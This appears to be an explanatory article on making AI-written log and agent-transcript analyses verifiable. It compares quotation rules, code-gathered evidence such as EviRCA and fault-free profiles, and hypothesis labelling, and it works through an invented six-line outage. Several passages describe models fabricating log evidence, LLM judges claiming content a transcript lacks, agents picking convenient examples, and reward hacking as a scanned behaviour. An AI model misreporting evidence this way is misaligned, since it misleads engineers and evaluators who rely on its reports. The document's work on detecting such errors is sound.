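# Quoted Evidence and Inferred Causes in AI-Written Log Analyses

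## Logs, claims and root causes: the terms and an example

A log is a time-ordered record that a computer system writes as it runs. A typical line contains a timestamp, the name of the program that wrote it, a severity label such as INFO, WARN or ERROR, and a short message. Engineers use logs to debug software, monitor running systems and reconstruct failures. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, calls logs a primary source of evidence for this work. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that for 84% of failures in distributed systems (systems whose parts run on many machines), the logs contain every event that triggered the failure.

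AI agents leave logs too. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and acting on the results. Its log is the transcript: the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) would also keep everything the agent received before it started, such as instructions and tool settings, and the grade its answer got, to give a full picture of a test run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes these records as semi-structured. Tracing software fixes the types of steps and how they nest, but the agent and its tools write mostly free text at each step.

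Language models now read both kinds of record and write reports on what happened and why. The explanation is usually a root cause, the fault or condition that started the chain of events that led to the failure.

### Who relies on the reports

Huawei runs a system called Log-Insight on its production services, which takes an incident's logs and returns a ranked list of possible root causes. It took 27 seconds on average when Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues evaluated it. They also describe a ByteDance system that diagnoses failures in automated software builds and releases, and that handled more than 1.07 million runs in a year. A third system, on the Volcano Engine cloud, explains alerts. Research in this area has also grown. Ma and colleagues found few papers from before 2023, a sharp rise in 2024 and a larger one in 2025. Most of these papers are about detecting anomalies or sorting raw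 log lines into patterns, but the share about root causes has been growing fast.

So far, the main users of transcripts are people who test AI agents. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout let them search and summarise transcripts in bulk. The paper by Kirgis and colleagues has authors from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and the research groups Transluce and Apollo Research, and it draws further examples from the evaluator METR.

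In one of their own analyses, the researchers used a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. They gave the transcripts, prompts and official answers to two LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output), which decided whether each answer deserved a pass. The researchers then checked the questions by hand, which was feasible because there were only 50 tasks. Half of the tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

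The recent figures on everyday use come from companies that sell monitoring software. In October 2026, Cisco's Splunk published a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke, and that more than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right.

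The second half of that sentence goes beyond the survey's findings. It is based on the 56% of respondents who cannot measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality", as Gibson (2026) puts it more fully in *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*. That wording covers AI workloads in general and does not single out agents that diagnose outages. The survey therefore supports "62% use agents to diagnose outages" and "56% cannot measure the quality of AI output", but not a figure for how many of the 62% have no check on the diagnoses they receive.

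Splunk also has a stake in both numbers, because it scheduled the general release of its own "AI SRE" (site reliability engineer) agent for June 2026. The agent's advertised tasks include finding the probable root cause of an incident. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents credit agents with faster detection of problems. Pogorelec adds that 14% say recovery got slower after agents arrived, and uses the term "verification tax" for the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer. Seeing when a model makes something up matters to 85% of respondents, and 58% say they can do it reliably. The 58% is a self-assessment, and respondents can't take into account invented answers they never noticed.

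Grafana Labs, another vendor, surveyed 300 IT and engineering decision-makers with the research firm ETR. *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026) reports that 52% say they are comfortable letting AI repair incidents entirely on its own. A wrong root cause would then lead to a wrong repair without anyone checking the diagnosis first. Practitioners seem to want to see the grounds for a diagnosis. APMdigest reports that in a separate Grafana Labs survey, 95% find it important that AI shows its reasoning. None of these surveys measured how often the diagnoses were right.

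### Why nobody checks by reading everything

A log can be too long for a person to read in full when checking a report on it. At Huawei, a single 30-minute incident can produce over two million lines, or about 1.2 billion characters, which would take a person 23 days to read at one line per second without sleep. Such a log is also about 26,000 times longer than the 46,000 characters that Huawei's model accepts in one request, so other software first reduces it to between 7,000 and 20,000 characters. A reader of the report therefore relies on that software's selection as well as the model's interpretation.

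Huawei's case is not extreme. *LogLite* (2025), a paper on compressing logs, cites more than 10 petabytes of logs on a busy day at Uber and 16 to 20 petabytes a day at WeChat (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Ma and colleagues point out difficulties besides length: lines from many services and machines arrive interleaved, the most informative events are often rare, and the format changes whenever the software does, which makes keyword search unreliable.

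Transcripts are shorter, but a single run can still take thousands of actions and millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents in production also emit four to five times more monitoring data, according to Kamal Hathi, who runs Splunk (Dubie, 2026, *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*).

In practice, a reader can check only the places in the log that a report points to. Huawei's operators consistently said that a key reason for adopting the system was the section of each report that lists the exact log patterns and their statistics. A pointer of this kind is an anchor, a quotation or line reference that ties a claim (one checkable statement in a report) to a particular place in the log.

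### An invented outage in six lines

The following short, invented log comes from an online shop with two services, checkout and payments. Checkout takes the customer's order and calls payments to charge the card. Payments keeps a pool of 50 connections, most likely to a database. Requests borrow connections from the pool and then return them.

```
L1  09:58:02  deploy checkout v41 to v42 complete
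L2  10:01:17  payments WARN pool 48/50 connections in use
L3  10:01:44  payments ERROR timeout acquiring connection after 5000 ms
L4  10:01:45  checkout ERROR 502 from payments
L5  10:03:10  operator restart payments
L6  10:03:40  payments INFO pool 3/50 connections in use
```

Suppose a model reads this log and reports that payments timed out at 10:01:44, that the payments pool was nearly full 27 seconds earlier, that checkout failed because payments failed, and that version 42 leaked connections. A finished report would probably state all four claims in one paragraph and in the same confident tone, even though the log supports them to very different degrees.

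The claim "Payments timed out at 10:01:44 while waiting for a connection" needs only L3 as evidence. The report can include L3 as a verbatim quotation, which is text copied from the log character for character. The quotation gives the claim full support, meaning that the quoted text alone establishes every part of it. Someone who knows nothing about payment systems could confirm this.

The 27 seconds is the difference between the times of L2 and L3, so no single line contains it, and "nearly full" comes from 48 out of 50. Quoting both lines fully supports the claim, and anyone can redo the subtraction. "The pool was full at 10:01:44" goes beyond the log, which has no reading of the pool at that moment and shows two connections still free at the last reading. The pool may well have filled up in between, or the database may have stopped accepting new connections.

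With "checkout failed because payments failed", the report infers a cause from the log, but the inference is small. L4 records an error in checkout and lists payments as its origin, and 502 is the standard web code for a server that got a bad response from another server it depends on. The claim as worded does not require a link between this error and the timeout in L3. Nothing in L4 establishes one, since the two lines share no request number and are merely one second apart.

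The claim "Version 42 leaked connections" is an unanchored inference, meaning a conclusion that no log line states and that the report does not derive from lines it cites. A connection leak is a bug in which code borrows a connection and never returns it, so the pool slowly fills. No log line mentions a leak, and no combination of lines establishes one.

Suppose the report now adds a quotation to this claim: *Version 42 leaked connections ("deploy checkout v41 to v42 complete", L1).* The quotation is genuine, so it will pass a check by a reader or by a program that matches quotations to the log. But L1 supports only the claim that a deployment finished at 09:58:02, not that the new version had a bug, let alone which bug. It also fits the claim poorly, because version 42 is a version of checkout, and the pool that filled up belongs to payments. Wang and colleagues note that when software builds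 data from agent logs, a link to the source can establish where an item came from, but not that it was derived faithfully.

L1 links version 42 to the timeout only by timing. The deployment came 3 minutes and 42 seconds earlier, and recent changes are a sensible place to look first. That makes version 42 an inferred cause, one that somebody proposes because it would explain the logged events. Other causes would explain them too. Customers may have rushed in at ten o'clock for a sale, a slow database could have made every request hold its connection for longer, or payments may have had its own leak for weeks. Version 42 might also have caused the timeout without leaking anything, if it sends each payment request twice. The restart does not help to choose between these explanations, because restarting payments empties the pool whatever had filled it, and L6 is a single reading taken 30 seconds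 later.

The claim may be true, but if a team accepts it, they will go back to version 41 and close the case. If the sale was the cause, the shop will then go down again at the next sale. A confirmed cause is one backed by a test or by evidence that rules out other causes. One such test is a replay, which reruns the failed case with one suspected factor changed. Here, the team would send the same traffic through version 41 and check whether the pool still fills. Kirgis and colleagues likewise advise against making causal claims from transcripts without an experiment or something close to one.

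A report on the same six lines could go wrong in two more ways. One is fabricated evidence, which is any quotation, event or identifier that the log does not contain. For example, the report might cite "09:57:30 payments INFO pool 4/50 connections in use", which is not in the log. That line would show that the pool was almost unused just before the deployment, and it would make the case against version 42 much stronger.

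A report can also mislead by quoting a genuine line without its local context, the lines just before and after it. Quoted alone, L6 suggests that payments recovered by itself, but L5, directly above it, shows that an operator restarted the service.

A report can thus be wrong about what the log contains or about what caused the failure, and fixing one kind of error may not fix the other. Three views on how to make such reports reliable differ partly in which kind of error they address. The first is that every claim should include a quotation from the log, so that readers can check it immediately and notice unsupported claims. The second is that ordinary code should do the searching, counting and comparing, and the model should only explain the results. The third is that a report should present any root cause as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it, even if the quotations fit it well.

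## The case for requiring a quotation behind every claim

Suppose the report on the shop's outage includes the invented pool reading from 09:57:30. If the report states only that the pool was almost unused before the deployment, a reader has to read through the log to learn that no such reading exists. If the report must quote its evidence, a program can search the log for the quoted text, find nothing and reject the claim. The program needs no knowledge of payment systems, and it can search two million lines as reliably as six.

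A quotation also saves readers time when the evidence is real. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people check an AI-written research report, tracing which passage supports which sentence takes more effort than reading. If the quotation is next to the claim, readers can skip the tracing and judge a single line. They can then spot weak claims, such as the leak in version 42, as well as invented ones.

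The rule also changes what counts as a complete answer. When an engineer asks why the pool filled up, a model can always produce a plausible cause, and an answer without one looks like a failure. Under a quotation rule, the model must leave out any cause it cannot support with a line from the log, and "the log does not show what filled the pool" becomes an acceptable answer. This matters most when the log does not contain the answer. Transluce warns users of Docent that models are more likely to hallucinate when the answer is not in the transcripts.

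Requiring citations may lead the model to make fewer false claims. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, report that LLM judges sometimes claim that a transcript contains something that is clearly not there. They say that forcing the judge to cite the relevant section, for example by line number, helps reduce these errors. The guide collects the experience of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other evaluators. It gives no figure for the reduction and calls for systematic research into some of its advice on designing judges.

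### GopherCite and its two checks

DeepMind built an early version of the rule into GopherCite, a question-answering model with 280 billion parameters. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes how the model was given web pages from Google Search and wrote each answer as a claim, a page title and a quotation from that page. LaMDA, a Google model from the same period, supplied only a web address, so users had to find the passage themselves.

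As the model wrote each quotation, the researchers' software allowed only text that matched the source exactly. Without this constraint, the model quoted verbatim about 75% of the time after its first round of training. Paid raters then judged whether the quotation supported the claim. They were told to pass an answer only if the evidence convinced them that all of it was true, and to fail any answer that needed extra information.

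One of the paper's comparisons shows why the human check is necessary. The researchers paired correct answers to 115 factual questions with genuine text from the relevant Wikipedia articles, so every quotation would pass a mechanical check. Raters accepted 3.5% of the pairs as plausible and supported when the text was a random sentence, 19.1% when it was the article's first sentence, 51.3% when it was the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer, and 83.5% when it was the passage that human annotators had picked.

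GopherCite gave good answers to 80% of the factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. DeepMind had trained it always to answer, but a second model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, scored each answer, and the system returned "I don't know" when the score fell below a threshold. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the two figures to more than 90% and more than 80% of the questions it answered. But out of 100 factual questions, the system would give 80 good answers if it tried them all and about 63 if it tried only 70, so more than half of the answers it withheld would have been good.

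GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, so the quotation was not necessarily the reason for the claim, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that it was. A model that writes log reports in this order can settle on version 42 and then look for a line that mentions it. Readers can still check the claim by comparing it with the line. But collecting quotations before drawing conclusions seems safer, and Dubois and colleagues similarly advise asking an LLM judge for its explanation before its grade.

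### What each kind of anchor permits

The claim that payments timed out at 10:01:44 could have any of four anchors:

| Anchor | Example | What a program can check | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document citation | "See the outage log" | The log exists | Find the evidence and judge it |
| Message or line pointer | L3 | The log has a line L3 | Open the line and judge it |
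| Verbatim quotation | "timeout acquiring connection after 5000 ms" | The log contains this text | Judge whether the text supports the claim |
| Quotation with local context | The text of L3, with L2 and L4 | The log contains these lines in this order | Judge the claim with the neighbouring events in view |

If a model cites only a line number and writes L4 instead of L3, a program will find a line at L4 and report no problem. If the model instead quotes the line but changes 5000 to 500, a search for the quoted text will fail. But a busy service can write the same timeout message thousands of times, so a quotation alone does not show which occurrence the report refers to. A quotation with a line number solves both problems, because a program can check that the quoted text appears on that line.

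The model can identify a passage and leave the copying to software. Anthropic offers a citation feature that returns positions in the source: page ranges for PDFs, character ranges for plain text, and block ranges for documents the user has already divided into blocks. With a character range, software can copy the quotation directly from the log, so the model cannot misquote it. By default the feature splits plain text into sentences, which suits prose better than logs, and Anthropic recommends user-defined blocks for transcripts.

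A program that checks quotations against a log should also require all parts of a quotation with an ellipsis to come from the same line. LinkML's *How It Works* describes a checker that looks for each part separately and requires only that the reference contain them all. Under that rule, a report on the shop could quote "v41 to v42 complete ... timeout acquiring connection" as if it described one event, even though the first half comes from L1 and the second from L3.

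How much local context to include depends on the kind of log. For transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading, say, five turns before and after a moment of interest, which can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. In a busy system log, thousands of lines from other services could separate a restart like L5 from the reading it explains. Software would then have to select context by service or request number instead of by position.

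### What Docent and Inspect Scout cite

Docent uses an analysis plan, a script that a user's coding agent writes. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step: query steps, which select and count records with database code, and reading steps, in which an LLM judge reads the records a query selects. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, the judge cites specific passages of its input to support its answer only if the person or agent who writes the step turns on citations for a text field.

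Docent makes this possible by labelling every message in the text that the judge reads. In the code documented in Transluce's *Transcript*, the fourth message of the first transcript has the label T0B3, because numbering starts at zero. A reading step can show the judge only a slice of a transcript, such as the three messages on either side of the first error. Messages in a slice keep their original numbers, so citations still point to the right place in the full transcript.

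Transluce limits each step of an analysis to citing what it received directly. In one of its examples, a judge summarises the agent's mistakes in each of 100 transcripts, and a second judge sorts the summaries into five to ten categories. The second judge can cite the summaries but not the transcripts. If a summary misdescribes a transcript, a claim about its category can have a valid citation and still be false. Readers have to follow the plan back to the transcripts to find the error.

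Inspect Scout is newer, first released in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute built it with the developer Meridian Labs, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. METR also uses it, and METR's *Running Scout Scans* lists reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) as one of the behaviours to look for. Scout runs "scanners", functions that look for a pattern in transcripts. Some match text and others use an LLM judge.

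Scout supports a judge's explanation with references to messages. Its standard prompt numbers the messages and includes an instruction to cite the ones the explanation refers to. In the example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the assistant declines to help a user hack into a neighbour's WiFi, and the judge reports the refusal and cites message M2. Scout then converts M2 into a link that the reader can click to open the original message. The prompt doesn't require a verbatim quotation, so the reader has to find the relevant words in the message, which is slow when the message is a tool result of several thousand words.

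The two tools' citations might suggest more checking than their documentation describes. Transluce's page on reading steps mentions no test of whether a cited passage exists or supports the sentence that cites it. Scout looks up each message number, but Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* does not specify what happens when a number matches no message. The lookup also does not test whether the message is relevant, so the link would have worked just as well if the judge had cited M1, the user's request, as evidence of the refusal.

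Both tools also hide some material from the judge by default. Scout removes system messages, which usually contain the agent's standing instructions, and Docent hides metadata such as scores. A judge cannot quote text it never received, so the settings have to be changed before it can support a claim that the agent broke its instructions.

Teams can add some of the missing checks themselves. Scout lets users define the fields of an answer, so they could add a field for a verbatim quotation and have code search the cited message for it. Judging whether the quotation supports the claim is harder and takes a person or another model. NIST, the US standards agency, is developing automated probes that examine the factual grounding of an agent's claims as it makes them and record the results in an audit trail.

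### Hypotheses with no line to quote

A strict quotation rule would remove some useful ideas from a report. For example, there is no reference to a sale in the shop's log, so a model following the rule could not suggest one as the cause. It could still suggest version 42 and quote L1. The report would then list only one possible cause, and only because it appeared in the log.

The usual remedy is to put hypotheses in a separate section of the report, labeled as untested. A hypothesis there doesn't need a log line that proves it, but the report should list the logged events it would explain and a way to test it. The entry for the sale could cite L2 and L3 and suggest comparing the number of orders at ten o'clock with the day before. For transcripts, Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend asking a model why an agent failed as a way to generate hypotheses, but they do not accept exploration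 alone as rigorous evidence. Transluce gives the same advice about comparisons, because a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if it is not valid.

This answers the objection, but it often puts the root cause, which readers usually want most, in the part of the report where quotations protect them least. An engineer may also paste the top hypothesis into a ticket without the heading that marks it as untested, and an AI agent may then carry out a repair based on it. Putting the word "untested" in each hypothesis as well as the heading would reduce this risk.

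### Facts that no single line contains

The rule may also favour claims that are easy to support with a quotation over claims that matter. Menick and colleagues point out that a short quotation cannot support some true statements, such as negative and statistical claims. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to list the occupation of every president. Reports on logs often need such claims, for example that a nightly backup never started or that errors tripled after ten o'clock. A model that needs a quotation for every claim may fill its report with error messages and fail to mention that the backup never started.

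Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for refusals in transcripts of cybersecurity tasks. They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases, but models phrased their refusals in different ways, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Their next scanner used an LLM to judge whole transcripts and included a category for agents that avoid the task without explicitly refusing. This avoidance may not be visible in any single message, because the evidence is everything the agent did instead of the task.

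At worst, requiring a quotation can favour a false claim over a true one. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer was harder to support, because a model can quote evidence for it only if some page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow.

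Part of the solution is to accept other evidence besides quotations. When a report claims that something is absent from the log, or gives a count, it can state the exact search, the period covered and the result, so that anyone can rerun the search. Menick and colleagues also propose using a second model to look for quotations that contradict a claim. This could catch a report that quotes L6 but leaves out the restart in L5. They think a negative claim could be accepted if the second model found no counterexample, but statistical claims would need stronger methods.

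Easily quoted facts can matter too. In an early demonstration with GPT-4o, Docent found that an agent was trying to use software packages that its test environment lacked. Transluce reports that adding the packages raised the share of tasks solved from 68.6% to 78%.

Requiring a quotation behind every claim does not prevent a report from leaving out an important event. A fixed list of questions would help, such as what failed first, what had changed beforehand and what ended the failure. The AI would answer each question with a quotation or state that the log does not show the answer. Readers would then notice an omission, but only if one of the questions covered it.

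## The case for letting code gather the evidence

A quotation rule leaves the model free to choose its own evidence. A model that has settled on version 42 as the cause can quote L1 without ever checking the number of orders. The Docent team warns in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (Transluce, 2026) that coding agents sometimes misread data or pick convenient examples, and that nobody can see this in the final output. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) observed that an agent that diagnosed outages by writing its own analysis code often left some files unexamined and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

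On the second view, fixed programs should gather the evidence the same way for every incident, and the model should only judge which candidate cause best explains the programs' findings. The same log always produces the same findings, so anyone can check them by running the programs again.

### How EviRCA prepares the evidence

In *EviRCA*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides the work this way to diagnose failures in applications made of many small services that call one another. Besides logs, these applications produce metrics (numbers sampled at intervals, such as processor use) and traces (records of the path each request takes from service to service). Engineers call all three telemetry.

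EviRCA first looks for anomalies in the metrics. It computes a baseline for each metric over the whole day, so that each component is compared with its own normal behaviour, and then chooses a test that suits the shape of the series. It discards flat series. A series that always sits near its maximum cannot rise above a threshold, so EviRCA marks it as uninformative and relies on other evidence. A series that rests near zero must jump by a large absolute amount, because even a tiny rise can be a huge relative change. Any other series must leave a band around its baseline. An anomaly counts only if it lasts several samples in a row.

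EviRCA then writes an evidence card for each anomalous pair of component and resource, such as one server's memory. The card records when the anomaly began, which metrics show it and which faults could explain it. Other detectors add cards for failed or slow calls in the traces and for bursts of telltale messages in the logs.

EviRCA next checks whether the evidence belongs to a container (an isolated package in which a service runs) or to the machine hosting it. A faulty machine may show no symptoms of its own while every container on it slows down. If several containers on one machine degrade together, EviRCA adds a card for the machine, but if one degrades and its neighbours stay healthy, the card stays with that container. Finally, if nothing crosses a threshold, EviRCA passes on the nearest misses as weak leads, so the model never starts with an empty list.

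For each new system, an engineer has to write an adapter, a file that lists the data formats, the components, which machine hosts what, and which faults can affect each resource. The rest of the code stays the same.

Only now does the language model start work. It has eight tools, none of which can change the data:

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `list_entries` | The anomalies found, or the weak leads |
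| `get_component` | All the evidence on one component |
| `get_kpi_series` | A thinned-out metric with its daily baseline |
| `get_golden_signal` | When users began to notice the failure |
| `get_call_graph` | Which services call which, ranked by delay and failure rate |
| `get_log_summary` | How often each type of log appears, against the daily baseline |
| `get_log_sample` | A sample of raw log lines |
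| `submit_answer` | Acceptance, or an error the model can correct |

According to Wang and colleagues, the model never reads raw telemetry, which keeps it from inventing data points and keeps its input short. The log sample is a useful exception because it gives the model some original text to quote. Even the time of the fault in the final answer comes from a card, though the model can still misreport a card.

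In one example from a telecom system, users began to notice a failure at 04:19. EviRCA produced six cards, covering two databases with brief spikes in connections shortly after 04:00, two slow containers and two machines with high processor use. The model ruled out the databases because their spikes came too early. One container had the longest delays, and its processor use had been unusually high since 04:19. A fault in the machine running it would probably also have slowed the neighbouring container, which was healthy. The model correctly identified the processor in the slow container as the cause. The healthy neighbour is evidence against a rival cause, and the shop's six-line log contains no evidence of that kind.

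### EviRCA's results

The researchers tested EviRCA on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures in a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace. Each question gives a 30-minute window and asks for some combination of the failure's time, component and reason. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right.

EviRCA got 43.9% of cases right with one model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 40.6% with another (Qwen3.7-Plus). The benchmark's own RCA-Agent, which writes and runs code on the raw data, got about 13% with either. A third method gave the model a sample of the metrics that engineers considered most diagnostic, but it reached at most 15.2%, so directing the model to those metrics was not enough. Across the three systems, EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than RCA-Agent and took a third to a twentieth of the time. On the bank's cases, it used about 102,000 tokens each,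 against RCA-Agent's 1.53 million.

The researchers then removed one part of EviRCA at a time. On the telecom system, accuracy fell by 45.1 percentage points without traces and by 37.3 without the step that corrects the level, because faulty machines there showed up mainly as slow containers. Removing a short paragraph of expert advice lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the telecom system and did not lower it on the other two, so careful prompting explains little of the overall gain.

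Removing the log detector lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on the bank's cases, and the telecom system had no logs. EviRCA's accuracy therefore comes mostly from metrics and traces, so it is weak evidence about reports written from a log alone. The researchers did not test a version with the same cards that could also query the raw data, so it is unclear whether the restriction itself helps.

### Docent's recorded queries

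Docent applies part of the same idea to transcripts. The query steps in its analysis plans cannot change the data, and the reader sees each query above a table of its results. According to Transluce, any ID in the table links to the transcript that row came from.

Suppose a report claims that 31 of 400 runs ended in a timeout, a figure that no single message contains. With a query step, readers can see what counted as a timeout, rerun the count and open any of the 31 runs.

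When code gathers the evidence, readers can also see what the analysis left out. In a demonstration, Transluce asked a coding agent to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software fixes. The agent's query selected runs that had passed, sorted them by ID and stopped at 200. A reader can see from the query that the findings do not cover failed runs.

The model still decides what to look for, whereas EviRCA's engineers decided that in advance. Its plan can therefore give an accurate count of the wrong thing. If some runs record "timeout" and others "deadline exceeded", a query for the first phrase will return the same low count every time. Docent also returns at most 10,000 rows per query, so a script that counts the rows it receives can undercount a large collection. Counting inside the database avoids this.

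Rerunning a plan is a weaker check on its reading steps, which rely on an LLM judge. Transluce's Docent reuses the stored result of any step whose inputs and settings have not changed, so an identical answer may only mean that Docent did not run the judge again.

### Why a striking line can be weak evidence

Code can also measure how often a quoted line appears when nothing is wrong, which the quotation alone doesn't show. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenRCA's bank, whose records cover ten days and 136 incidents. They divided the time between incidents into ten-minute windows and ran an existing extraction program on each. Among other things, the program flags log lines that contain words such as "error" and "failure".

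The bank's four Tomcat servers host Java applications. Java regularly frees memory that a program no longer needs, which is called garbage collection, and the servers log it with the words "GC (Allocation Failure)". The message is routine, though it sounds alarming. The program flagged these lines in 82 to 87% of the fault-free windows. In the incident windows where they appeared, the server that wrote them was the root cause in only 8 to 15%. A report could accurately quote such a line as evidence of a memory fault, and a reader who doesn't know Java might well believe it.

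The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a line supports a suspected cause:

P(line | cause) / P(line | not the cause)

The likelihood ratio for a log line is the probability that the line appears if the suspected component caused the failure, divided by the probability that it appears if something else did. Multiplying the prior odds that the component was the cause by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the line.

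If a line appears in 85% of windows without the fault, its likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose an engineer initially considers the bank's 14 candidate components equally likely to be at fault. The odds on any one Tomcat server are then 1 to 13, a probability of 7.1%. After the engineer reads the garbage-collection line, the odds are at most 1.18 to 13, a probability of 8.3%.

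The same arithmetic applies to the 8 to 15%. If a server was the root cause in 15% of the incidents with the line, it must have been the root cause in at least 13% of all incidents. Nearly all of the 15% then reflects how often that server fails, and the line adds very little evidence that it was the cause.

A rare signal can be much stronger evidence. On one of the Tomcat servers, a measure of cache memory crossed the alarm threshold in only 17 windows in ten days, and 13 of them fell within incidents. The other four are about 0.3% of the 1,269 fault-free windows. The ratio of the measure's crossing rate in failures this server caused to its rate in fault-free windows could therefore be as high as 300, and it would still be about 30 if the measure crossed the threshold in only one in ten of those failures. The same server's Java memory use, by contrast, crossed the threshold in 97% of fault-free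 windows. The extraction program presented both metrics to the model in the same format, without indicating which one rarely crossed the threshold.

The second probability should come from incidents that another component caused, and fault-free windows are only a substitute for these. Servers may behave differently during such incidents. If an outage elsewhere reduced traffic to Tomcat, garbage collection would become less frequent. If the line appeared in only 60% of such incidents, the maximum ratio would rise to 1.67. Extra traffic would lower it towards 1. The fault-free windows are also ten minutes long, while the incident windows are thirty, and a routine line is more likely to appear in a longer window.

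The ratio of 1.18 also applies only to the presence of the line. The number of occurrences can be informative, since a server that logs forty times its usual number of garbage collections may really be short of memory. The line's absence can be informative too, with a ratio of up to 1/0.15, or 6.7, if only 15% of windows without the fault lack it.

Counts can show both that errors have become more frequent and that normal messages have stopped. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a shopping application, where a program counted each type of log message before and during an incident. Refused connections to the inventory service rose from 43 to 609, and successful stock lookups fell from 3,205 to zero. The model cited these counts when it named the inventory service as the cause. Quoting one refused connection would have been much weaker evidence,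 because there were already 43 before the incident.

### What the fault-free profiles gained

Lee and colleagues add this background rate to the model's prompt, stating next to each metric or log signal how often the program flags it in fault-free windows, for example "fires in 0.39 % of normal windows". The prompt lists components with the rarest signals first. The researchers also changed the program to compare each metric with the whole fault-free period instead of the few minutes before the incident, which was too short a time to show the full range of Java memory use. This cut the share of fault-free windows in which the program flagged that metric from 97% to 4%.

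The first component in the new prompt was the root cause in two thirds of the bank's incidents. In the old prompt, the component with the largest anomaly score was the root cause in 8% of them. The full system answered 48.7% of the bank's questions completely correctly, using a model with 4 billion parameters. OpsAgent, the source of the old extraction program, answered 18.5% completely correctly with a 14-billion-parameter model.

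Part of that gain comes from training the model to make better final choices. The untrained small model averaged about 4% across the three OpenRCA systems with the old prompt and 20% with the new one, and training raised this to 33%. The new prompt also makes it clearer when each anomaly began, so the background rates may not account for all of the rise from 4% to 20%. Larger models did not make up for poor extraction, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored between 10 and 11% with the old prompt.

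A profile needs enough history. With about half a day of fault-free data, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points on average, but with only 1.7 hours, accuracy on the bank's incidents fell by 29.1 points. The researchers also used data from after each incident, which an engineer would not have during an outage.

### Evidence that nobody thought to extract

The program that flagged routine garbage collection was fixed code too, so using a program does not guarantee good evidence. A program can also miss the decisive evidence. For example, one that reads only the checkout and payments logs will never detect a sale.

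Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates cloud incidents, did well where engineers had prepared queries for a known type of failure, and badly on anything new. In *The Agent that investigates itself*, the team's sanchitmehta (2026) writes that preparing everything in advance "creates a ceiling". The team switched to giving the agent source code, runbooks and past notes as files it could search itself. Its score on new kinds of incident rose from 45% to 75%, based on whether the on-call engineer thought it had addressed the actual root cause. Microsoft is describing its own product and does not give the number of incidents.

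Bi and colleagues tested the objection on 90 failures from eight datasets, comparing three simple set-ups with five published agents whose designers had prescribed much of the investigation. Averaged over three mid-tier models, the simple set-ups ranked a true root cause first in 65 to 77% of cases and the published agents in 16 to 53%. One of the published agents follows fixed procedures and never reads logs when the chosen procedure has no step for them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote its own analysis code and performed best.

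But in the weakest of the simple set-ups, a program selected the evidence and the model judged it in a single call, which is close to what the second view recommends. This set-up still beat the best published agent by 12 points. Prescribing how the model should investigate may therefore do more harm than selecting its evidence. An experiment by Gopal and Krishnan, in which every version of their system received the same extracted evidence, gives some support for this. On one part of OpenRCA, removing a prescribed five-step procedure doubled the number of solved cases from 11 to 22 out of 78, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One step in the procedure favoured whatever had gone wrong first, and a similar habit in the shop example would favour the deployment as the cause.

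EviRCA addresses the objection that missing evidence is the smaller problem. In 22.5% of its failures on single-fault cases, the faulty component was missing from the evidence. More often (35%), the model blamed another component that was affected by the fault and had a stronger anomaly. Gopal and Krishnan similarly found at least one anomalous reading for the faulty component in 69 of 70 cases.

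This is a weak test, because a component can be on the list without the reading that would identify it as the cause. In the old prompts that Lee and colleagues examined, the root cause was on the list in 99% of incidents, but the model still had little evidence to distinguish it from the other components. The average also obscures a serious gap, since the true component was missing from the evidence for 89.6% of the network faults that EviRCA got wrong in the online marketplace. And OpenRCA has a fixed list of possible faults that someone writing an adapter can consult in advance, so it cannot show how EviRCA would handle the new kinds of incident that worried Microsoft.

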